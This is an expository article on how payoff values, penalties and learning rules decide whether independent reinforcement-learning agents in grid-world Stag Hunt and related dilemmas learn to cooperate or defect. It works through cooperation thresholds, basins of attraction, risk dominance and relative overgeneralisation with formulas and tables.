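# How reward values determine which strategy agents learn in grid-world social dilemmas

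## Social dilemmas, grid worlds and independent learners

A grid-world social dilemma is a simple computer game in which two or more learning programs, called agents, move around a small board and collect rewards. All of them do well if they cooperate, but each also has an option that is safer or more profitable for itself and worse for the group. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use these games because they can set every reward by hand and see which behaviour the agents learn.

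Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, put two agents on a 5×5 grid with one stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant earns 1 point, and the plant reappears elsewhere. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each earns 5 points. An agent that steps on it alone loses *g* points, a penalty the experimenter sets. The stag moves towards the nearer agent every turn but never catches one that keeps moving away.

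So the designer chooses the reward for a plant, the reward for a joint hunt and the penalty for a failed one. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same game for any number of agents on a board of any size, and requires only that the reward for the stag be higher than for the plant and that a failed hunt carry a penalty. Researchers have chosen a range of values within these limits. Nesterov-Rappoport (2022), in *The Evolution of Trust*, kept the rewards of 1 and 5 and set the penalty at 0.5 or 1. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) uses rewards of 2 for a plant and 5 for a joint hunt, with a penalty of 2. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, set the rewards at 25 for the stag and 2 for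 a plant, with a penalty of 1 for hunting alone.

These choices can decide the outcome. *AllenAct* (2020), which presents a software framework for training agents in simulated environments, rebuilt the stag board and trained pairs of agents under four different penalties. The agents learned to hunt the stag together when the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2, but to collect plants separately when it was 3. The question is therefore which strategy the agents learn as the numbers change and the rules of the game stay fixed.

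### The four payoffs

It helps to shrink the game to a single encounter in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Four letters then cover everything that can happen to a player. *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, *S* the payoff for cooperating with a defector, *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and *P* the payoff when both defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when it satisfies these inequalities:

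1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
3. $2R > T + S$: two players do better by cooperating every time than by taking turns to exploit each other.
4. Either $T > R$ or $P > S$, or both.

The last line creates the dilemma, because without it no player would have a reason to defect. If $T > R$, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the difference $T - R$ is called greed. If $P > S$, a player loses by cooperating with a defector, and the difference $P - S$ is called fear.

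Leibo and colleagues give three standard examples. The last column of the table lists the outcomes from which neither player gains by switching alone.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Fear (P − S) | Greed (T − R) | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 | one cooperates, the other defects |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | both cooperate; both defect |

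In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection earns one point more whatever the partner does, so both greed and fear favor defecting. In Chicken, only greed does. Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 3, but defecting against a defector earns 0, when cooperating would earn 1. In the Stag Hunt, the only motive for defecting is fear. Cooperating with a cooperator earns 4 and defecting earns 3, so a player has reason to defect only when unsure that the partner will cooperate.

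The stag board fits this last pattern. If we treat it as a single encounter, $R = 5$, $S = -g$ and $T = P = 1$, so greed is −4 and fear is $1 + g$. Raising the penalty $g$ therefore increases fear without changing greed. This is a rough approximation, because an episode contains many plants and many chances to hunt. To find the payoffs of whole strategies, researchers have to estimate an empirical payoff matrix by playing trained agents against each other.

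Fear and greed also apply to larger groups. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of grid-world dilemmas, compares the average payoff of cooperators with that of defectors as the number of cooperators grows. Fear is present if defectors earn more than cooperators when few agents cooperate, and greed if defectors earn more when many do.

### Nash equilibrium

The stable outcomes in the table are Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. We can find one by holding one player's choice fixed and working out the other's best reply. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses this method to explain why some games have one equilibrium and others several. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best reply to either choice, so mutual defection is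 the only equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, the best reply depends on the partner. Cooperation is the best reply to cooperation (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and defection is the best reply to defection (1 rather than 0), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

The signs of fear and greed are enough to tell which of the two symmetric outcomes are equilibria. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when greed is zero or negative. Mutual defection is one when fear is zero or positive. The Stag Hunt meets both conditions. (It also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random with particular probabilities, but Peysakhovich and Lerer set it aside because a small shift in either player's beliefs sends learning away from it.)

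Equilibria of the same game can have very different payoffs. In the standard Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each and two defectors get 1 each, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. As Garrido-Merchán points out, we therefore learn little about how well agents are doing from the fact that an algorithm has converged to a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call the equilibrium with the higher payoffs payoff-dominant. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a partner who plays each action half the time, and it may not be the payoff-dominant one.

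### From one choice to a whole board

Agents in a grid world choose moves such as left or right, and an observer has to infer cooperation from a long run of these moves because no single action means "cooperate". The standard model for this setting is the Markov game. At each step the game is in some state (here, the positions of the agents, stag and plants), and all agents choose an action at once. The state and the actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, or given whatever part of the state the agent observes.

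An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counted for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% as much as an immediate one. Discounting matters in a stag hunt because a plant is often close by, while a joint hunt may take several steps to arrange.

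In a Markov game, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, rather than single choices, in which no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

### Independent learners

Most experiments in these grid worlds use independent learners. Each agent improves its own return and treats the other agents as part of the environment, like the walls or the stag. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about one another's learning.

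Q-learning is one common way to build such an agent. The agent keeps an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the return it will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\eta$ a small learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one so that it keeps exploring. Leibo and colleagues started their agents with entirely random moves and lowered the share of random moves to one in ten during training. A board has too many states for a practical table of estimates, so they computed the estimates with a neural network (a deep Q-network).

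Under this update rule, the reward values affect which action an agent learns to prefer. Suppose, ignoring later rewards, that the partner joins half of the agent's hunts. With a penalty of 1, the agent's estimate for hunting moves towards 2, the average of 5 and −1, so hunting looks better than a plant worth 1. With a penalty of 4, the average is 0.5, so the plant looks better. The two options tie at some probability of cooperation between 0 and 1, called the cooperation threshold.

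Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of action values. After a period of play, the agent compares the return that followed each action with the return it expected, then makes actions that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. Larger differences produce larger adjustments, so a large penalty for hunting alone lowers the probability of hunting more than a small one does. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular version that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In independent PPO, every agent runs its own copy of the algorithm on its own rewards. Yasir and colleagues trained their stag hunters this way, and Guo and colleagues include the method in *SocialJax* because it is stable and widely used.

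Both kinds of learner face a problem that changes as their partner learns. If the partner's policy stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and Garrido-Merchán shows that the optimal solution to that problem is a best reply to the partner. But each time the partner changes its policy, the same action in the same state starts to produce different rewards, so the usual proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies. An estimate that the agent built while its partner was wandering at random may also be badly wrong once the partner has learned to hunt.

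Peysakhovich and Lerer describe how doubt can reinforce itself in a Stag Hunt. A little doubt about the partner makes the safe action the better one, so the agent hunts less, and the partner then has less reason to hunt. Each successful hunt can also make the next more likely. If independent learners settle on fixed, non-random strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but which one depends on where the agents started and how they learn.

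### Two things a change of reward can do

Editing a reward can change which equilibria exist. In the standard Stag Hunt, raising *T* from 3 to 5 makes greed positive, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising *S* from 0 to 2 instead, with *T* still at 3, makes fear negative, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

Other changes to the rewards keep the same equilibria but change which one the agents reach. Lowering *S* from 0 to −3 in the same game leaves both equilibria and their payoffs unchanged, since neither involves anyone cooperating alone. But it raises fear from 1 to 4, so a learner with an unreliable partner has much more to lose by cooperating. Peysakhovich and Lerer stress that payoffs nobody receives at any equilibrium still help to determine which outcome agents learn. The penalty on the stag board is one such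 payoff. In the single-encounter reading, joint hunting and separate foraging are both equilibria at every penalty, so the switch in the *AllenAct* experiment looks like a change in the equilibrium reached.

A designer can add rewards to a Markov game without changing its Nash equilibria by assigning a number $\phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and giving each agent an extra $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves this, and also proves that for any other form of bonus based on the states, there may be some game whose equilibria it changes. The equilibria stay the same because the bonuses cancel along the way. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) shows that in games without an end, the bonuses over a whole run add up to a constant that depends on the starting state and that no policy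 can affect.

Keeping the equilibria does not determine which one the agents find. *Coordinating the Crowd* notes that a fixed potential may still lead learners to a worse equilibrium, and treats equilibrium selection, the problem of steering them to a good one, as a separate task.

Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, give another condition that preserves equilibria. They show that in a deterministic environment, a new reward function leaves each agent's best replies unchanged if it ranks all possible courses of play in the same order as the old one. The Stag Hunt with *S* lowered to −3 is a small example, because the four payoffs keep their order and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both remain equilibria. But a ranking omits how much better or worse one outcome is than another, and an agent that cannot predict its partner needs that information to decide whether a hunt is worth the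 risk.

Rewards are only one influence on which strategy agents learn. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) compares several learning algorithms on a nine-by-nine stag hunt with a single payoff matrix. With most of the algorithms, including one with mild risk aversion, both agents ended up choosing stag. With strong risk aversion, they ended up choosing hare, the safe option.

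Yasir and colleagues kept the rewards and the algorithm fixed. They varied whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or wandered at random, which made eight versions of the game. Two agents that hunt together earn 50 points between them in an episode, and two that forage earn 4. In five versions the average ended well above 4, so the agents must have been hunting together at least some of the time. In the other three it rarely exceeded 4, which means the agents almost always foraged. The stag wandered at random in all three, though it also did so in one of the five more successful versions. Peysakhovich and Lerer saw something similar when they made the stag run away from the agents. The pair never learned to hunt, because two agents exploring at random hardly ever land on a fleeing stag at the same moment, so they had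 almost no chance to learn from the reward of 5 for catching it.

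## How the four payoffs fix the tipping point between cooperation and defection

Suppose that, in a single encounter, a player expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$. Cooperating then earns $pR + (1-p)S$ on average, and defecting earns $pT + (1-p)P$. Cooperating is better by

$$p(R-T) - (1-p)(P-S).$$

Here $R-T$ is what a player gains by joining a cooperator instead of exploiting it, and $P-S$ is fear. In a Stag Hunt both are positive. The advantage of cooperating therefore rises in a straight line as $p$ goes from 0 to 1, starting negative and ending positive, and it equals zero at exactly one point:

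$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

The cooperation threshold is $p^*$. A player does better by cooperating if it thinks its partner will cooperate with probability above $p^*$, and by defecting if it thinks the probability is lower. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives the same formula for every two-action game in which each player wants to match the other.

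The standard Stag Hunt ($R=4$, $S=0$, $T=3$, $P=1$) has a threshold of exactly one half. Lowering $S$ to −3 raises it to 0.8, so a player should cooperate only if it expects its partner to cooperate at least four times out of five. On the stag board, with $R=5$, $T=P=1$ and $S=-g$, the threshold is $(1+g)/(5+g)$. Penalties of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 put it at 0.27, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.50. The agents in the *AllenAct* experiment hunted at the three smaller penalties and foraged at 3, the penalty that brings the threshold to one half. That may be a coincidence, because one encounter only roughly approximates a whole episode, but one half is also where the risk-dominant choice changes from hunting to foraging.

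### Risk dominance

Cooperation is risk-dominant, the better reply to a partner who plays each action half the time, when $p^*$ is below one half. That happens when $R-T$ is larger than $P-S$, which we can rearrange as

$$R + S > T + P.$$

Mutual cooperation is the payoff-dominant equilibrium of every Stag Hunt, because $R > P$. Whether it is also risk-dominant depends on the payoff values, and when $p^*$ is above one half, mutual defection is risk-dominant instead.

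Hunting is risk-dominant when $p^*$ is below one half, but Peysakhovich and Lerer say in a footnote that $p^*$ must exceed one half. This contradicts the end of the same footnote, which correctly says that the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, because a higher $p^*$ makes the basin of hunting smaller. Their main text also calls mutual foraging "the risk-dominant equilibrium" without any condition, but in the single-encounter version of their stag board, that is true only for penalties above 3.

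### From the threshold to a basin of attraction

The threshold determines what a player should do given its belief about its partner. Learners change their behaviour over time, so we also need to know where a pair ends up from each starting point.

Peysakhovich and Lerer consider two players who each hold a belief about how likely the other is to hunt, play the better reply to it, and revise it after every round. Hunting raises the other player's belief and foraging lowers it, so the pair ends up hunting if both beliefs start above $p^*$ and foraging if both start below. If one belief starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on the learning rule.

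For policy-gradient learners we can work out this mixed case. Let player 1 cooperate with probability $\theta_1$ and player 2 with probability $\theta_2$. Player 1's expected payoff is

$$U_1 = R\,\theta_1\theta_2 + S\,\theta_1(1-\theta_2) + T\,(1-\theta_1)\theta_2 + P\,(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2).$$

The gradient is the rate at which this payoff changes as player 1 cooperates more:

$$\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial \theta_1} = \theta_2(R-T) - (1-\theta_2)(P-S) = K(\theta_2 - p^*), \qquad K = (R-T)+(P-S)$$

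Player 2's gradient is $K(\theta_1 - p^*)$ by the same steps. Each player's gradient depends only on how often its partner cooperates, so player 1 becomes more cooperative when player 2's cooperation rate is above the threshold, however cooperative player 1 already is.

Now let both probabilities move continuously, each at a rate equal to its gradient. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

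$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1+\theta_2) = K(\theta_1+\theta_2-2p^*), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(\theta_1-\theta_2) = -K(\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

In a Stag Hunt $K$ is positive, so the players grow more alike while their total moves away from $2p^*$, faster and faster. They end in mutual cooperation if

$$\theta_1 + \theta_2 > 2p^*$$

and in mutual defection if the sum is smaller. The limits of 0 and 1 do not upset this result. While one player is above the threshold and the other below, the higher probability is falling and the lower one rising, so neither pushes against a limit.

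Suppose the threshold is 0.857 and player 1 starts out always cooperating. If player 2 starts out cooperating with probability 0.75, the two players' probabilities sum to 1.75, just above the required 1.714 (twice the threshold), and the pair learns to cooperate. If player 2 starts at 0.6, the sum is 1.6 and both end up defecting.

We can draw all possible starting points as a square with sides of length 1. For a threshold of at least one half, the starts that lead to cooperation form a triangle in the corner where both players always cooperate. Its two equal sides have length $2(1-p^*)$, so cooperation's basin of attraction has area

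$$2(1-p^*)^2.$$

When the threshold $p^*$ is below one half, the triangle is the basin of defection, and the remaining area, $1-2p^{*2}$, is the basin of cooperation. The two basins are equal when $p^*$ is one half, so under this learning rule the risk-dominant equilibrium always has the larger basin.

Most programs adjust a score for each action, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, rather than adjusting the probabilities directly. Under softmax, probabilities close to 0 or 1 change very slowly. The boundary between the basins still passes through the point where both players are at $p^*$, but it now curves and ends at the two corners where one player always cooperates and the other never does. When $p^*$ is above one half, this curve enlarges the cooperation basin. Solving the softmax equations for $p^* = 0.857$ gives a cooperation basin covering just under 10% of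 the square, compared with 4.1% under direct adjustment.

Under any rule that moves each player up its own gradient, the pair cooperates if both players start above $p^*$, where both gradients are positive, and defects if both start below it. Cooperation's basin therefore covers at least $(1-p^*)^2$ and at most $1-p^{*2}$ of the square of starting points.

All these areas are based on the assumption that every starting point is equally likely. A new neural network often gives its actions nearly equal probabilities, which puts the pair close to the centre of the square. From the exact centre, both players move towards cooperation if $p^*$ is below one half and towards defection if it is above, so risk dominance alone determines the outcome. Real learners also estimate their gradients from a limited sample of games, and errors in those estimates can move a pair across a nearby boundary.

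### How rarely learning finds cooperation when S is very low

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved an upper limit on the chance that policy-gradient learners reach mutual cooperation. Their Theorem 1 covers Stag Hunts in which $R - T = \epsilon(P - S)$ for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, so that fear outweighs the gain from joining a cooperator. If each player's starting probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of reaching mutual cooperation is at most

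$$\frac{2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1+2\epsilon+\epsilon^2}.$$

Substituting $R-T = \epsilon(P-S)$ into the formula for the threshold gives $p^* = 1/(1+\epsilon)$. The denominator of the bound is $(1+\epsilon)^2$, so the bound equals

$$1 - \frac{1}{(1+\epsilon)^2} = 1 - p^{*2}.$$

This is the area of the whole square minus the part where both players start below the threshold. The proof relies on at least one player's probability rising at the start, which requires at least one player to be above $p^*$. The theorem is correct, but its bound is loose because many pairs that meet this condition still fail. For example, at a threshold of 0.857, the bound counts a pair starting at 0.9 and 0.1, although their sum of 1.0 is far below 1.714.

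Tang and colleagues use $R=4$, $T=3$ and $P=1$ as their example and try four values of $S$. The table compares their bound with the exact basin under direct, continuous gradient ascent.

| S | p* | Basin of cooperation, 2(1 − p*)² | Bound from Theorem 1, 1 − p*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 0.41% | 8.9% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 0.07% | 3.8% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 0.02% | 2.0% |

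The bound is about six times the basin at $S=-5$ and about a hundred times the basin at $S=-100$. For small $\epsilon$, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the basin in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of times training must be restarted from new random policies to find cooperation grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$. With the exact basin, the number grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, which means about 25 starts on average at $S=-5$ and about 5,200 at $S=-100$. Their PPO training runs at the same four values of $S$ also rarely ended in cooperation, and did so less often as $S$ fell.

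Tang and colleagues' remedy, reward randomization, changes the payoffs during training. They draw new values of $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$ at random between −1 and 1, train a pair of agents on the altered game, and score the agents' behaviour with the original payoffs. Some of the random games have a low threshold or no reason to defect, so cooperation is easy to learn there. They prove that $N$ such runs produce a cooperating pair with probability at least $1-0.6^N$, or 99.4% for ten runs. This guarantee does not depend on how low $S$ is in the original game.

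### The plane of fear and greed

Since greed is $T-R$, we can also write the threshold as

$$p^* = \frac{\text{fear}}{\text{fear} - \text{greed}}.$$

We can place any two-player game of this kind on a map with fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical. Stag Hunts fill the lower right quarter, where fear is positive and greed is negative. Games on the same straight line out from the origin have the same threshold. It is one half on the diagonal, where fear equals the gain from joining a cooperator. The threshold rises to 1 towards the horizontal axis, where greed is zero, and falls to 0 towards the vertical axis, where fear is zero.

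Crossing either axis turns the Stag Hunt into another game. Above the horizontal axis, it becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defection is the better reply however much a player trusts the other to cooperate. To the left of the vertical axis, cooperation is the better reply whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears. Within the Stag Hunt, the basin of cooperation shrinks to nothing as greed rises towards zero, so learners may stop cooperating well before mutual cooperation stops being an equilibrium.

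Increasing fear alone never moves the game across an axis, so mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium and $p^*$ stays below 1 however low $S$ goes. But at $S=-100$, direct gradient ascent reaches mutual cooperation from only about one in 5,200 random starts.

Chicken is in the upper left quarter, where fear is negative and greed is positive. The gradient formula still holds, but $K$ is negative, so the difference between the players' probabilities grows while their sum goes back to $2p^*$. The player who starts out more cooperative ends up always cooperating, and the other learns to exploit it.

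The next table starts from the example with $S=-5$ and changes one thing at a time. The basins again assume direct gradient ascent.

| Change | Fear | Greed | p* | Basin of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (R = 4, S = −5, T = 3, P = 1) | 6 | −1 | 0.857 | 4.1% |
| Raise S to −4 | 5 | −1 | 0.833 | 5.6% |
| Lower P to 0 | 5 | −1 | 0.833 | 5.6% |
| Raise R to 5 | 6 | −2 | 0.750 | 12.5% |
| Lower T to 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.750 | 12.5% |
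| Raise T to 5 (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 6 | 1 | none | 0% |
| Raise S to 2 (no dilemma) | −1 | −1 | none | 100% |
| Multiply all four payoffs by 10 | 60 | −10 | 0.857 | 4.1% |
| Add 3 to both R and T | 6 | −1 | 0.857 | 4.1% |

A very small increase in $R$, the reward for joint success, lowers the threshold by $p^*/K$ per point, while the same increase in $S$, which reduces the penalty for cooperating alone, lowers it by $(1-p^*)/K$. At a threshold of 0.857, the effect of $R$ is six times as large. A player at the tipping point faces a partner who cooperates six times out of seven, so by cooperating it receives $R$ six times as often as $S$. Lowering $T$, for example by fining players who exploit a cooperator, has the same effect as raising $R$.

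The advantage of raising $R$ rather than $S$ shrinks as the threshold falls, and disappears at one half. Cooperation is risk-dominant when $R+S$ exceeds $T+P$, so adding a point to $R$ helps as much as adding one to $S$. In the example, $R+S$ is −1 and $T+P$ is 4, so the designer needs to add slightly more than five points in total, either to one payoff or split between the two.

### Changes that do nothing

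The changes in the last two rows of the table do not move the threshold. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number multiplies fear and greed by that number, so the number cancels out of $p^*$. The gradients also scale by that number, so learning follows the same path at a different speed. This holds exactly for the idealised learner, but in practice the size of rewards can affect training.

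Adding the same amount to $R$ and $T$ gives a player a bonus whenever its partner cooperates. The player gets this bonus whether it cooperates or defects, so the bonus cannot affect its choice. Fear, greed and both gradients stay the same. The same holds for adding an equal amount to $S$ and $P$, the payoffs a player receives when its partner defects. Game theorists call games that differ only in these ways strategically equivalent, and *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) notes that they have the same Nash equilibria.

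The difference $R-P$, which measures how much better off the players are when both cooperate than when both defect, does not appear in the threshold or the gradients. Adding 1,000 to $R$ and $T$ in the example raises the payoff from mutual cooperation to 1,004 per player, while mutual defection still gives 1, but the basin of cooperation remains 4.1% of the square. Subtracting 4 from the original $R$ and $T$ instead lowers the payoff from mutual cooperation to 0, less than the 1 from mutual defection, and the basin is again 4.1%. A larger reward for joint success therefore helps these learners only if it widens the gap between $R$ and $T$.

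### Risk dominance in the long run

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance, set out a general procedure in 1988 for picking one equilibrium of any game. *General Social Agents* (2025) says the procedure first removes equilibria that are worse for everyone than some other equilibrium, and later compares the riskiness of those that remain. In a Stag Hunt, it therefore selects mutual cooperation however low $S$ is, because mutual defection is removed before riskiness is compared.

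Models of learning populations lead to a different result. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which the more successful strategy spreads, but players also keep switching strategy at random (mutation). It finds that in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, a large population ends up at the risk-dominant one in the long run.

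Suppose 100 players meet at random in a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 0.857. If everyone cooperates, 15 simultaneous mistakes lower the share of cooperators to 85%, and defection becomes the better reply for everybody. If everyone defects, it takes 86 simultaneous mistakes to make cooperation the better reply. When mistakes are rare, 15 at once are far more likely than 86, so the population spends nearly all its time defecting.

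However, the long run can be very long. If each player independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, 15 or more mistakes coincide about once in nine trillion rounds. Over any realistic period, such a population stays where it started. The result also assumes many players who meet at random and mistakes that never stop, whereas a grid-world experiment often has two agents, a fixed training budget and exploration that fades. Basins of attraction are a better guide for those experiments. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* shows that under replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies spread in proportion to their success, a strategy with the larger basin is also risk-dominant.

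Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme reached the same equilibrium in 1993 without mutations. In their model, each player observes the payoffs with a small private error and must reason about what the other player may have observed. As the errors shrink towards zero, ruling out dominated strategies step by step leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Playing it Safe* (2023) points out that this result does not establish whether the same equilibrium would be selected if the players' attitude to risk changed.

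In the population models, it does not always survive. Mohammadi and colleagues replace the average payoff with the entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta X}]$, where $X$ is the uncertain payoff. A positive $\beta$ gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative $\beta$ to bad ones. The threshold keeps its form, but with $e^{\beta x}$ in place of each payoff $x$:

$$p^*_\beta = \frac{e^{\beta P}-e^{\beta S}}{(e^{\beta R}-e^{\beta T})+(e^{\beta P}-e^{\beta S})}$$

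In the standard Stag Hunt, this moves the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.05 when $\beta = 1$ and to about 0.95 when $\beta = -1$. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a sufficiently risk-seeking population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and a sufficiently risk-averse population settles on the equilibrium whose action has the highest worst-case payoff, which in a Stag Hunt is mutual defection. The changes that had no effect before also matter to risk-sensitive players. Adding the same amount to $R$ and $T$ lowers the threshold for risk-seeking players and raises it for risk-averse ones.

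Mutual defection can also prevail among much simpler learners. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, starts with learners that make an action more probable each time they take it, by an amount proportional to the reward. According to the companion paper, *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025), these learners may still be defecting in the long run in a Stag Hunt where mutual defection is risk-dominant, because of the loss a player suffers when its partner departs from an equilibrium. Chasparis then gives each learner an aspiration level, a slow running average of its past rewards, and weakens the reinforcement of any action that yields less than this average. Such an action gains probability only slowly, so the learner has more time to explore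 the alternatives.

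## The penalty for trying to cooperate alone

Lowering $S$ raises the threshold $p^*$ and shrinks cooperation's basin of attraction. That calculation assumes each learner knows the true slope of its payoff. A real learner has to learn what its actions earn by trying them, so a penalty for failed cooperation also affects what it discovers. This can lead agents to a bad outcome even when their interests are identical.

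Claus and Boutilier showed this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) with what is now called the penalty game. Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table, where $k$ is zero or negative.

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
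| **Agent plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents share every reward, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. The game has three equilibria in which neither agent randomises: both play a, both play c, or both play b. The reward is 10 in the first two and 2 in the third. To get 10, the agents have to settle on the same action, either a or c. If one plays a and the other plays c, both incur the penalty $k$.

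### How the evidence disappears

Suppose $k$ is −100 and both agents begin by choosing at random. Action a then earns $(10 + 0 - 100)/3 = -30$ on average. Action c earns the same, and b earns about 0.67. Against a random partner, b earns the most on average whenever $k$ is below −8.

A single bad round can be enough to push both agents towards b. If two Q-learners start with a learning rate of 0.1 and all estimates at zero, and one plays a while the other plays c, the first agent's estimate for a and the second agent's estimate for c both drop to −10. The first agent would then need nine joint successes in a row with a to bring its estimate above 2. It is unlikely to get them, because it now prefers other actions and its partner now avoids c. Both agents drift towards b, which starts to give a reward of 2 regularly.

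Once both agents play b, the penalties mostly stop as well. An agent that tries a on its own earns 0, so its estimate for a rises back towards 0 and stays below 2. It can discover the 10 only if its partner tries a in the same round. If each agent explores in 10% of rounds and then picks any of the three actions at random, they both play a about once in 900 rounds. Each of the two mismatches, a with c and c with a, is just as likely. When both agents leave b, they therefore earn −45 on average, so further exploration reinforces the choice of b.

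Claus and Boutilier varied $k$ from −100 to 0 and averaged the results over 100 trials. The closer $k$ was to 0, the more often the agents reached an equilibrium worth 10. They plotted these results for agents that can see each other's actions and estimate the value of each pair of actions separately, and noted that independent learners follow the same general pattern. Seeing the partner's actions did not remove the problem, because an agent that expects its partner to choose at random has good reason to avoid a and c.

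### Relative overgeneralisation

This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because each agent's part in the worse equilibrium does better when the others act arbitrarily. They credit the idea to R. Paul Wiegand, who found it in evolutionary algorithms that breed several populations side by side and score each individual by how well it does with members of the others. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* describes the winners in such a system as "jacks-of-all-trades", which do reasonably well with an average partner but may be poor with the best one.

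This can happen without a negative reward. Wei and Luke describe a shared-reward game in which both agents earn 10 if they both play *a* and nothing if only one does. If neither plays *a*, they earn 5 when both play *b*, 6 when one plays *b* and the other *c*, and 7 when both play *c*. Against a random partner, *a* averages 3.3, *b* averages 3.7 and *c* averages 4.3, so learners that choose actions by their average reward tend to settle on *c*. A large penalty lowers the best action's average much further.

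Wei and Luke also say that relative overgeneralisation needs at least three actions per agent when rewards are shared. With two actions, suppose that joint cooperation pays $R$, joint defection pays $P$, and the shared reward is $x$ when only the first agent cooperates and $y$ when only the second does. Against a random partner, the first agent prefers defection if $R + x < y + P$, and the second if $R + y < x + P$. Adding the two inequalities gives $R < P$, so the agents cannot both prefer defection if joint cooperation pays more than joint defection.

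Relative overgeneralisation can arise in the Stag Hunt with only two actions because, when just one player cooperates, that player gets $S$ and its partner gets $T$. Against a random partner, cooperation averages $(R+S)/2$ and defection averages $(T+P)/2$. Defection looks better if $T + P > R + S$, which is also the condition for mutual defection to be risk-dominant. In a two-action Stag Hunt, relative overgeneralisation is therefore the same thing as a pull towards a risk-dominant bad equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán lists cases where noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium among those where single-agent reasoning fails in games.

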